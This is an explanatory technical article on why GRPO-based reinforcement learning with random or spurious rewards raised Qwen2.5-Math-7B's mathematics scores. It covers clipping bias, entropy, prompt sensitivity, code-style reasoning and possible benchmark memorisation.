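# Why training on random rewards can improve a language model: clipping bias, falling entropy and distribution sharpening

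## Why should a random reward teach a model nothing?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, such as a mathematics question, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers like those more probable. Developers use RLVR widely to build models that reason at length. The obvious explanation for why it works is that the rewards carry information about which answers are right.

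Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that account in *Spurious Rewards*. They replaced the checker with a coin flip and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team had specialised for mathematics. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families often gained nothing. Researchers have since disagreed about what changed the model when the rewards were random and why that change raised its score. Both disputes start from a short mathematical argument that random rewards should, on average, leave the model unchanged under the simplest form of the training method.

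### From predicting text to checking answers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can give different answers. A complete answer drawn during training is called a rollout. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the "policy" and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.

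A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers usually add further stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), who named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding completions that a program had verified. Much of the random-reward research skips the middle stages and applies RLVR directly to a base model, so habits from pretraining reach the reinforcement learning stage mostly intact.

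The reward in RLVR is normally 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. It doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer by accident gets the same reward as one that derives it.

### One GRPO update

RLVR usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An update begins with a frozen copy of the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For each prompt $x$, this copy generates a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per prompt, and Shao and colleagues used 16.

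Next, each rollout receives a reward $r_i$. In the original work a learned reward model supplied it, and RLVR puts a checker in that place. GRPO then converts rewards into advantages, which measure how a rollout did relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a filler opening sentence. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need.

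Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training will raise the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth rollouts and lower it for the second and third. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero because the group's own mean is subtracted from each reward. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the missing gradient as a serious weakness of RLVR on hard problems, where every rollout in a group may fail.

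The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights would most increase the training objective. To get more out of each batch of rollouts, training usually takes several gradient steps on it before generating new ones. Shao and colleagues generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, 1,024 in all, and used 128 per gradient step, which makes eight steps per batch. From the second step onwards the model in training differs from the frozen copy that wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for the mismatch with the importance ratio, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy:

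$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of rollout $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it in that rollout. At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1. Each later step raises some ratios and lowers others.

All of these quantities meet in the objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

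$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and over the rollouts that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generates, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The experimenter sets $\varepsilon$ to a small number, often 0.2. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero,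 so only the reward term could change the model in their experiments.

### What clipping removes

Clipping is older than GRPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on one batch of data, but found that doing so without constraints often led to "destructively large policy updates". They compared several remedies on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without constraints and 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

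Suppose a token had probability 0.40 when the frozen copy generated it, and earlier steps on the same batch have already raised that to 0.50, a ratio of 1.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits on the ratio correspond to probabilities of 0.32 and 0.48. If the token's advantage is +1, the objective takes the smaller of 1.25 and 1.20. The result, 1.20, is a constant with zero gradient, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is −1, the objective takes the smaller of −1.25 and −1.20. The result, −1.25, still depends on the ratio, so the token still has a gradient, which lowers its probability.

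If the token's probability has instead fallen to 0.30, its ratio is 0.75. A negative advantage then produces no gradient, but a positive one still raises the token's probability. In general, clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise, clipping doesn't change the update. Lambert shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by working through all six combinations of sign and region.

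One step can move a token's probability ratio past the clipping limit before clipping has any effect. Clipping also has no effect on the first step of a batch, when every ratio is 1. DeepSeekMath used only one step per batch in its main run, so clipping could not have contributed to the result that made GRPO known.

### The average of a random push

A random reward replaces the checker's score with one drawn independently of the prompt and the rollout. Each rollout gets 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ in their main experiments and also tried values from 0.001 to 0.7, with $\gamma = 0$ as a control.

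The four rewards in the worked example, 1, 0, 0, 1, could as easily have come from coin flips as from a checker, and GRPO would treat them identically. But when rewards are random, each rollout's expected advantage is zero. The rollouts in a group are interchangeable because their content doesn't affect their rewards, so they all have the same expected advantage. Since the advantages in a group always sum to zero, that expected advantage must be zero. If the coin is fair, swapping the 1s and 0s in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, and the swapped pattern is exactly as likely as the original. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, therefore conclude that the advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero.

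With a biased coin, the positive and negative advantages differ in size, but each rollout's expected advantage is still zero. At a reward probability of $\gamma = 0.001$ and 16 rollouts per group, about 98 per cent of groups contain no reward and contribute nothing to the update. Nearly all the rest contain exactly one, and the rewarded rollout's advantage of +3.87 balances the −0.26 that each of the other fifteen gets. At $\gamma = 0$ no rollout is rewarded, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change.

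The step from advantages to gradients is brief. Without clipping, and with no penalty term, a token's contribution to the gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its importance ratio, divided by the length of the rollout. A random reward makes the advantage independent of the text, so the expectation splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\, \rho_{i,t}\right] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\, \rho_{i,t}\right] = 0$$

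Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This argument, which Shao and colleagues give in their appendix, requires that a rollout's reward has not already influenced the weights used to compute its ratio. That is true on the first step, and on later steps in a batch if each step uses prompts that the earlier steps did not. If training reuses the same rollouts, the reward and the weights are only approximately independent.

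Although the gradient is zero on average, each batch still gives one that moves the weights. The next batch moves them in an unrelated direction, so they drift randomly. In the simplest picture, a hundred equal steps in a constant direction carry the weights a hundred step-lengths, whereas a hundred in independent random directions typically carry them about ten. A single run might therefore finish with a higher score than it started with by luck, so showing a real effect convincingly requires repeated runs that tend to change in the same direction.

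The obvious gap in the proof is that it leaves out clipping. Whether clipping zeroes a token's gradient depends on both the sign of the advantage and the ratio, so the expectation no longer splits into two factors. Shao and colleagues attribute the nonzero average update to clipping.

### "Most of the rewarded answers were correct anyway"

Without clipping, a random reward should give a model no net push toward correct answers, even if most of its answers are already correct. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. A fair coin rewards, on average, six correct answers and two wrong ones, and leaves the same number of each unrewarded. GRPO gives unrewarded rollouts a negative advantage and lowers their probability, which offsets the gain for the rewarded correct answers. Shao and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that a competent model learns from random rewards because most of the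 answers they reward are correct.

With a real checker, each correct rollout in the same group would get an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so every update would favour correct answers. Random rewards also give many correct answers a 1, but wrong answers are just as likely to get one.

The explanation also holds without normalisation. A plain policy gradient uses the raw rewards, so an unrewarded answer has no effect. If a model can give only two answers, the right one with probability 0.75 and a wrong one with probability 0.25, random rewards will land on the right answer three times as often on average. But each rewarded right answer has a smaller effect, because probabilities must sum to 1 and an answer that is already likely has less room to rise. In the standard parametrisation, one rewarded right answer gives a push of size 0.25, and one rewarded wrong answer gives a push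 of size 0.75 in the opposite direction. Since right answers are rewarded three times as often, the pushes cancel on average, and an unclipped update does not favour an answer just because it is more likely. Lambert states the general rule that adding to the reward any quantity that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

### Rewards that are wrong without being random

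A spurious reward is any reward that has little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Random rewards are one kind. The other kinds in this research still depend on what the model wrote, which is an important difference. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds an inverted reward to the ones that Shao and colleagues devised.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 when | What links it to the text |
|---|---|---|
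| Ground truth | its answer is correct | correctness |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | agreement with the model's usual answer |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | the presence of the box |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority-vote answer known to be wrong | agreement with a common error |
| Inverted | its answer is wrong | correctness, with the sign reversed |
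| Random | a coin with bias $\gamma$ comes up heads | nothing |

The ground-truth row is there for comparison, and majority vote is better described as weak than spurious, since a model's most common answer is often right. With the format reward, if three of four rollouts put their final answer in a box, those three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, whether or not their mathematics is correct. Every group that contains both boxed and unboxed answers pushes the model towards the box and whatever tends to accompany it, and these pushes add up across batches. Rewarding matches to incorrect labels also pushes the model in a consistent direction, though towards wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels are close to the true answer, so matching them still reinforces largely sound reasoning.

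Gains from these rewards may be surprising, but no theorem rules them out. The random reward is harder to explain because its advantages are independent of what the model generates. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, notes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that it is the only reward in the set with this property. An explanation that works for format rewards or wrong labels may therefore not apply to it.

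### What else should stay put

If random rewards have no average effect on the weights, they should have little systematic effect on how varied the model's answers are. The usual measure of variety is entropy. For a model that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

When there are only two possible answers, an even split between them has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. A split of 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits, 99 to 1 has 0.08, and complete certainty has zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a model that gives the wrong answer 99 times in 100 has the same entropy as one that gives the right answer that often.

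Chen and colleagues discuss an approximation from earlier work for how one update changes entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\; A(x,y)\big)$$

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If likely answers tend to earn high advantages, the model concentrates on them and entropy falls. Entropy rises if unlikely answers tend to earn them instead. A random reward is unrelated to how likely an answer was, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay the same. However, the formula keeps only first-order terms and assumes no clipping. Chen and colleagues still observed entropy changing under random rewards, and they attributed this to those two simplifications, mainly the assumption of no clipping.

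The prediction that has drawn the most attention concerns accuracy, which researchers in this field measure mainly on three sets of math problems. MATH-500 is a fixed selection of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, in subjects such as algebra and number theory. AMC contains problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. AIME contains problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for students who do well in the AMC.

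Shao and colleagues took one answer per problem on MATH-500 and averaged eight attempts on the other two benchmarks. For a model that gets about half of MATH-500 right, the choice of problems alone gives the score a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so a change of twenty points is well outside the noise. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so its scores vary more. The 2025 AIME has the advantage that its problems were written after the knowledge cutoff of every model that Shao and colleagues trained.

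## What happened when models were trained on random rewards?

If random rewards give a model no net direction, training on them should leave its score roughly where it started. Research on faulty checkers leads to the same expectation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards. They describe a checker by two error rates: $\rho^+$, the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward, and $\rho^-$, the chance that a correct answer earns none. If errors depend on nothing but correctness, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

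$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. If rewards are instead decided by flipping a coin with bias $\gamma$, wrong answers are rewarded with probability $\gamma$ and correct ones go unrewarded with probability $1-\gamma$, so $J$ is zero for any $\gamma$. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments on code generation matched these predictions, but the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not.

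### The training runs

Shao and colleagues trained on problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers, and varied the reward from run to run. They used a constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a clipping limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. They sampled rollouts at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They included no penalty for drifting from a reference model and no term to raise or lower entropy, so the training objective in the random-reward runs contained only the coin-flip rewards and the clipping rule.

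Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the main results come from 300 training steps. A step appears to mean one batch of 64 prompts with its eight gradient updates, since Shao and colleagues count one-eighth as many updates when they make only one per batch. If so, a full run used about 307,000 rollouts and 2,400 updates.

The incorrect-label run differed from the others in its training problems as well as its reward. Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong, so this run used a smaller and presumably harder set.

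### Five rewards on one model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500 before training, and training on each of the rewards raised that score. Each final score below is the starting score plus the reported gain.

| Reward | Score after 150 steps (%) | Score after 300 steps (%) | Gain over 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
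| Incorrect label | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

The final scores are averages over ten training steps, so an unusually high score at the last step affects them less. The gains from random and correct rewards did not change between the 2025 and 2026 versions of *Spurious Rewards*. The other figures come from the 2025 version.

Three of the five runs had levelled off by step 150. The random-reward run was still climbing and gained another 5.8 points, while the format run lost 8.2, so which of these two rewards looks better depends on when training stops. Before the paper came out, Lambert's post on Interconnects listed gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Those gains ranked the five rewards in the same order as the scores at step 150.

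Random rewards had produced only 54 per cent of the gain from correct rewards after 150 steps, and about 74 per cent after 300. The revised abstract by Shao and colleagues is therefore generous in describing the random-reward gain as "nearly matching" the gain from correct rewards. The final gap of 7.7 points is well above the benchmark's sampling error. The model also reached its final level much sooner with correct rewards.

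The incorrect-label result seems to conflict even more sharply with the formula. If every label is wrong, a correct answer never earns a reward, so $\rho^-$ is 1 and $J$ is negative. But the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the text of the answer, whereas this reward consistently favours one answer to each problem. Some of the labels may also have been right. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and colleagues, who also built labels from a model's wrong answers, found 16.4 per cent of them to be correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. The random reward avoids both complications because it has no labels.

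Shao and colleagues describe similar trends on AMC. However, the text of the 2025 version gives AMC gains of 13.8 points for format rewards, 24.1 for incorrect-label rewards and 21.4 for random rewards, which are identical to the MATH-500 gains. This is almost certainly a copying error, so those numbers can't be used to judge the size of the AMC effect.

### Changing the coin

The model improved more slowly with random rewards than with any of the others. Shao and colleagues tested whether the probability of a reward mattered by repeating the experiment with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and with zero as a control. In all four runs with a nonzero probability, accuracy fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The probability affected how soon accuracy rose but had little effect on the level it reached. Nothing changed in the control run, which is mathematically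 necessary.

The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising because it ended at a similar level to the fair-coin run. About 98 per cent of groups contain no reward at that setting, so typically only one prompt per batch contributed to the update, compared with nearly all 64 when the coin was fair. The similar results suggest that the plateau depends more on the model than on how much noise the training injects.

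These runs also make it less likely that the headline number came from one lucky random walk. A random walk with no preferred direction should sometimes lower accuracy, but accuracy rose in all four runs. Shao and colleagues also repeated the standard random-reward run with several random seeds and saw consistent gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that Alibaba pretrained on the same corpus, responded less. Its MATH-500 score started to rise only after about 100 steps of random rewards, and its AMC score gained 4.9 points. Shao and colleagues conjecture that such rewards bring out more knowledge in larger models because those models retain more from pretraining.

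### A low starting score

The significance of the 21.4-point gain depends partly on the starting score of 49.4 per cent. Shao and colleagues measured that score with Qwen's default instructions, which ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They then tried other prompts on the untrained model. Putting "Math Problem:" before each question gave 55.8 per cent, and two prompts from earlier research gave 61.6 and 63.2. A paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, gave the highest score, 68.8 per cent.

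Irrelevant text raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the 21.4 points gained from random-reward training. The model evidently performs well below its ability with the default prompt. The original weights could already produce much of the random-reward gain, and starting from a better prompt would have made the reported gain smaller. Shao and colleagues caution that meaningless prompts do not always help. This sensitivity to prompts makes it less likely that the model learned new mathematics during training, but it doesn't explain why training on noise moves the model towards its better behaviour.

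### Llama, OLMo and the other Qwen models

Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same rewards. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four came from Meta's Llama 3 family, and two were versions of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute for AI model whose training data is public.

The two OLMo models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. OLMo2-7B began at 9.0 per cent on MATH-500, so its flat result was not due to a lack of room for improvement. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which began at 36.8 per cent, improved when the reward carried information about the answer, as correct labels and majority votes do. With other rewards, the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

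Both general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly on MATH-500 and AMC with every reward except the random one, even when the rewards were based on incorrect labels. Random rewards helped less reliably, especially in the smaller model. On AIME, Shao and colleagues report that weak and spurious rewards still worked for these models, except for random rewards. The finding that spurious rewards work on Qwen models therefore doesn't fully extend to random rewards, for which the evidence is strongest in the mathematics-specialised models.

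Random rewards seem to help little if a model has already been through reinforcement learning. The Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including correct ones. Shao and colleagues suspect that these models had plateaued before the experiment.

Every model got the same training settings, so a flat curve for Llama or OLMo shows that random rewards failed under those settings, and different ones might do better. A side experiment by Shao and colleagues shows how much settings can matter. They retested one-shot RL, a published method that trains on a single problem with its correct answer. Their version brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8 per cent on MATH-500, while the checkpoint released by the method's developers scored 71.2 per cent in the same evaluation. Shao and colleagues attribute the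 difference to an entropy term they had left out. The stage of pretraining matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained large gains from random rewards in some runs that began from intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2.

This mattered for other research because many papers had tested new reward schemes only on Qwen models, where almost any reward raised the score. Shao and colleagues tried two such schemes, one-shot RL and rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer. Both worked well on Qwen models but often had no effect on other models.

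### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The gains on the two AIME sets are the hardest to explain as better reasoning. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards, 10.3 from format rewards, and 10.2 each from incorrect labels and random rewards. On the 2025 problems, correct rewards were still clearly better, while the other rewards produced anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

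On a test this short, 10.2 points is about three problems and 4.5 points is a little over one. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may mean nothing. The contrast between the years is larger than that, but it comes from only a few problems.

They suggest that the 2025 problems are less like what Qwen saw in pretraining, so a reward that only draws out existing knowledge has less to draw on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that the model had memorised answers to the older problems and that training made it recall them more often. Both explanations fit the AIME scores. Difficulty may also play a part, since scores and gains were lower on the 2025 set for all the models. But difficulty cannot fully explain the results, because correct rewards still visibly improved scores on the 2025 problems.

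### From an open question to clipping bias

Shao and colleagues were cautious about the cause when they released *Spurious Rewards* in June 2025. In the abstract, they hypothesised that RLVR was somehow bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, and they called the exact mechanism "a topic for future work". Their main example was code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of a solution and predicts the output without running it. The body of the paper already included a derivation of clipping bias, the difference that clipping makes to the expected gradient, and experiments on it. But they presented this explanation as a conjecture and allowed that other factors might contribute.

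In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues moved clipping bias into the abstract as the explanation. They now write that it "can amplify high-prior behaviors learned during pretraining", meaning behaviours the model already tends to produce, and they treat code reasoning as a case study of one such behaviour. The abstract no longer mentions the gains from format rewards, incorrect labels and majority votes, which leaves the random reward as the central result. This suits the new explanation, because only the random reward gives training no direction, so the direction has to come from something else.

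Shao and colleagues also became firmer about what the gains mean. In the revised abstract, they write that the large gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they recommend that researchers include spurious rewards as a control when testing a new training method. If random rewards raise the score nearly as much as the new reward does, little of the gain can be attributed to the new reward.

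Chen and colleagues, who also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with random rewards, dispute that clipping drives the improvement. Mao and colleagues, writing seven months after the revision, still call the clipping explanation a conjecture.

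## Does more code-style reasoning account for Qwen's gain?

Shao and colleagues' revised explanation for the random-reward gain is that training makes a model do more of what it already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, which goes together with correct answers. Researchers can test whether the extra Python accounts for the extra correct answers without knowing why training amplifies existing tendencies. Gupta and Joshi list amplified code reasoning as one of three competing explanations, alongside memorised benchmark answers and the model's general strength, and they consider the question open.

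### Python that the model never runs

Shao and colleagues give an example of code reasoning in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers a MATH-500 problem. The problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model gives the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates and writes that it will compute the result in Python. It then writes a short program that prints the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences, followed by a line of output, 10.816653826391969. The model had no interpreter, so it produced that number one token at a time, like the rest of its text. The number matches the exact distance, √117, to 14 decimal places.

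However, the problem doesn't require a decimal. The model goes back to the formula and uses algebra to get √(36 + 81) = √117 = 3√13, which is correct. The algebra would have been enough without the program. Shao and colleagues count an answer as code reasoning if it contains the string "python", so this answer counts, and so would one that solved the problem in words and added a program as a check. They therefore measure how often code appears, which may differ from how often the answer depends on it.

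The predicted output is unusually precise. In an Interconnects post, Lambert reports that OpenAI's o3 model, working without code, got about eight decimal places right on the post's example, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth.

A second example may show where the habit came from. Asked what 999 is in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a conversion program and predicts the output 4323, but the right answer is 4343. With 1000, 998 or 100 in place of 999, it writes much the same program and predicts the output correctly. Shao and colleagues then reworded the question, asking how to express a quantity of 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. The model recognised the same problem but reasoned in words instead of code, getting 999 and 998 right and 100 wrong.

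They conjecture that the model's pretraining data included many mathematics problems with code solutions, and that the model writes code when a question is worded like those problems. On Interconnects, Lambert goes further and suggests that Qwen may have been trained on copies of benchmark questions with the numbers changed. If so, code reasoning would be hard to separate from memorisation.

### Models that do better with code and models that do worse

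Before training, 65.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python. Three of the other models that Shao and colleagues examined also wrote code.

| Model | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

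The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0 per cent in one place, 29 in another and 35.0 in a third. Only 28.0 is consistent with the model's overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. The 35.0 is probably a copying error, because it is also the percentage of answers without code.

Both mathematics-specialised models were far more accurate when they used code, while the other two models in the table were less accurate when they did. The Llama models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo2-7B wrote no code. OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B after further training on example answers, so it must have begun writing code at that stage.

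The evidence that code hurts accuracy is weaker than the percentages suggest, because these models gave few answers without code. OLMo2-7B-SFT answered only ten of the 500 problems without code and got four right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy without code is based on 39 answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 325 answers with code and 175 without, so chance can't explain its 33-point gap. But the two sets of answers are to different problems, and the model may have used code on the easier ones. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an answer can start in words and reach Python only later, as in the distance example. If it goes wrong early, it may never reach the code, and it would then count as a failure without code even if the lack of code didn't cause the failure.

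### Code use under each reward

With most of the rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code use rose to around 90 per cent within 15 training steps. Random rewards raised it more gradually, to as much as 95.6 per cent.

Random rewards don't favour code merely because it is more common. In slides about their work, Shao and colleagues argue that the penalties for unrewarded code answers cancel the rewards for other code answers. They give the same reason for rejecting the idea that random rewards favour correct answers merely because most answers are correct.

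Accuracy rose along with code use during the random-reward run, and Shao and colleagues treat this correlation as strong evidence for their hypothesis. A comparison between rewards is less favourable to the hypothesis. The next table shows the percentage of answers with code under each reward, calculated from the counts they report for step 150.

| Reward | Answers with code (%) | MATH-500 score (%) |
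|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.0 | 49.4 |
| Ground truth | 47.4 | 78.2 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | 76.4 |
| Incorrect label | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Format | 93.2 | 71.4 |
| Random | 82.0 | 65.0 |

Excluding random rewards, the runs that used more code had lower scores. With correct rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then fell below its starting level while accuracy kept improving. Shao and colleagues attribute the later decline to better reasoning in words and take it as a sign that correct rewards teach the model something real. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can therefore reach its highest scores without using more code than it did at the start, so using more code is at most one of several ways to improve its score.

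### Where the extra correct answers came from

To see how changes of strategy relate to the gain, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups according to whether the model used code before and after training. These are the results for 150 steps of random rewards:

| Strategy before and after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 (61.2%) | 155 (57.8%) | −9 |
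| Code, then language | 57 | 34 (59.6%) | 41 (71.9%) | +7 |
| Language, then code | 142 | 34 (23.9%) | 98 (69.0%) | +64 |
| Language, then language | 33 | 15 (45.5%) | 31 (93.9%) | +16 |
| All problems | 500 | 247 (49.4%) | 325 (65.0%) | +78 |

Three of the four group sizes in their diagram for this run are the same as those for the incorrect-label run, and they don't add up here. The table instead gives the sizes that fit the diagram's totals and accuracies. The model used code on 325 problems before training and 410 afterwards, and each accuracy must correspond to a whole number of problems.

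Shao and colleagues measure a group's contribution as its share of the net increase in correct answers:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct after in group } d - \text{correct before in group } d}{\text{correct after overall} - \text{correct before overall}}$$

The problems on which the model switched from language to code accounted for 64 of the 78 extra correct answers, or 82 per cent. Their share was lower under every other reward, and only 25 per cent under correct rewards. It averaged 58.3 per cent over all five rewards, compared with 78.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

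The calculation shows that most of the random-reward gain came on problems where the model switched to code, but not that the switch caused it. It counts every improvement on those problems as an effect of the switch, including any that would have happened anyway. As a rough comparison, accuracy rose by 48.5 points on the 33 problems that the model answered in words both times, slightly more than the 45.1 points on the problems where it switched to code.

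That group is small, and its problems were easier to begin with. The ground-truth run has a larger group of 103 problems that the model answered in words both before and after training. The model's accuracy on them rose from 28.2 to 88.3 per cent. The starting accuracy is almost the same as the average for all answers without code, so these problems weren't unusually easy. Answers in words could evidently improve a great deal, at least when the rewards were informative.

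### Holding accuracy fixed

Another way to estimate the effect of code is to suppose that training changed only how often the model used it. Answers with code would then still be right 60.9 per cent of the time and answers without it 28.0 per cent. Raising code use from 65 to 82 per cent would give a score of

$$0.82 \times 60.9 + 0.18 \times 28.0 \approx 55.0$$

This is a gain of 5.6 points, a little over a third of the 15.6 points the model actually gained by step 150. More code would not close the gap either. The same calculation gives 59.5 per cent at the peak code use of 95.6 per cent, and 60.9 per cent if every answer contained code, whereas the random-reward run reached 70.8 per cent by step 300.

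The shortfall at step 150 is ten points, or 50 correct answers, and nearly all of it comes from the answers without code. Of those 90 answers, 72 were right, whereas only about 25 would have been right at the old rate of 28.0 per cent. That difference accounts for about 47 of the 50. Of the 410 answers with code, 253 (61.7 per cent) were right, which is barely better than before and accounts for about three.

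Some of that difference could come from a better choice of strategy. If the model stopped using code only on problems it could solve equally well in words, the old average for answers in words would underestimate its accuracy on them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model had answered only 49 of the same 90 problems correctly before training.

The answers in words must therefore have improved in some other way. They may have become less repetitive or more likely to end with a properly formatted answer, or the model may have recalled memorised answers more often. Shao and colleagues observe that code answers often avoid the repetition that affects Qwen2.5-Math's other answers, so part of code's advantage may have little to do with calculation.

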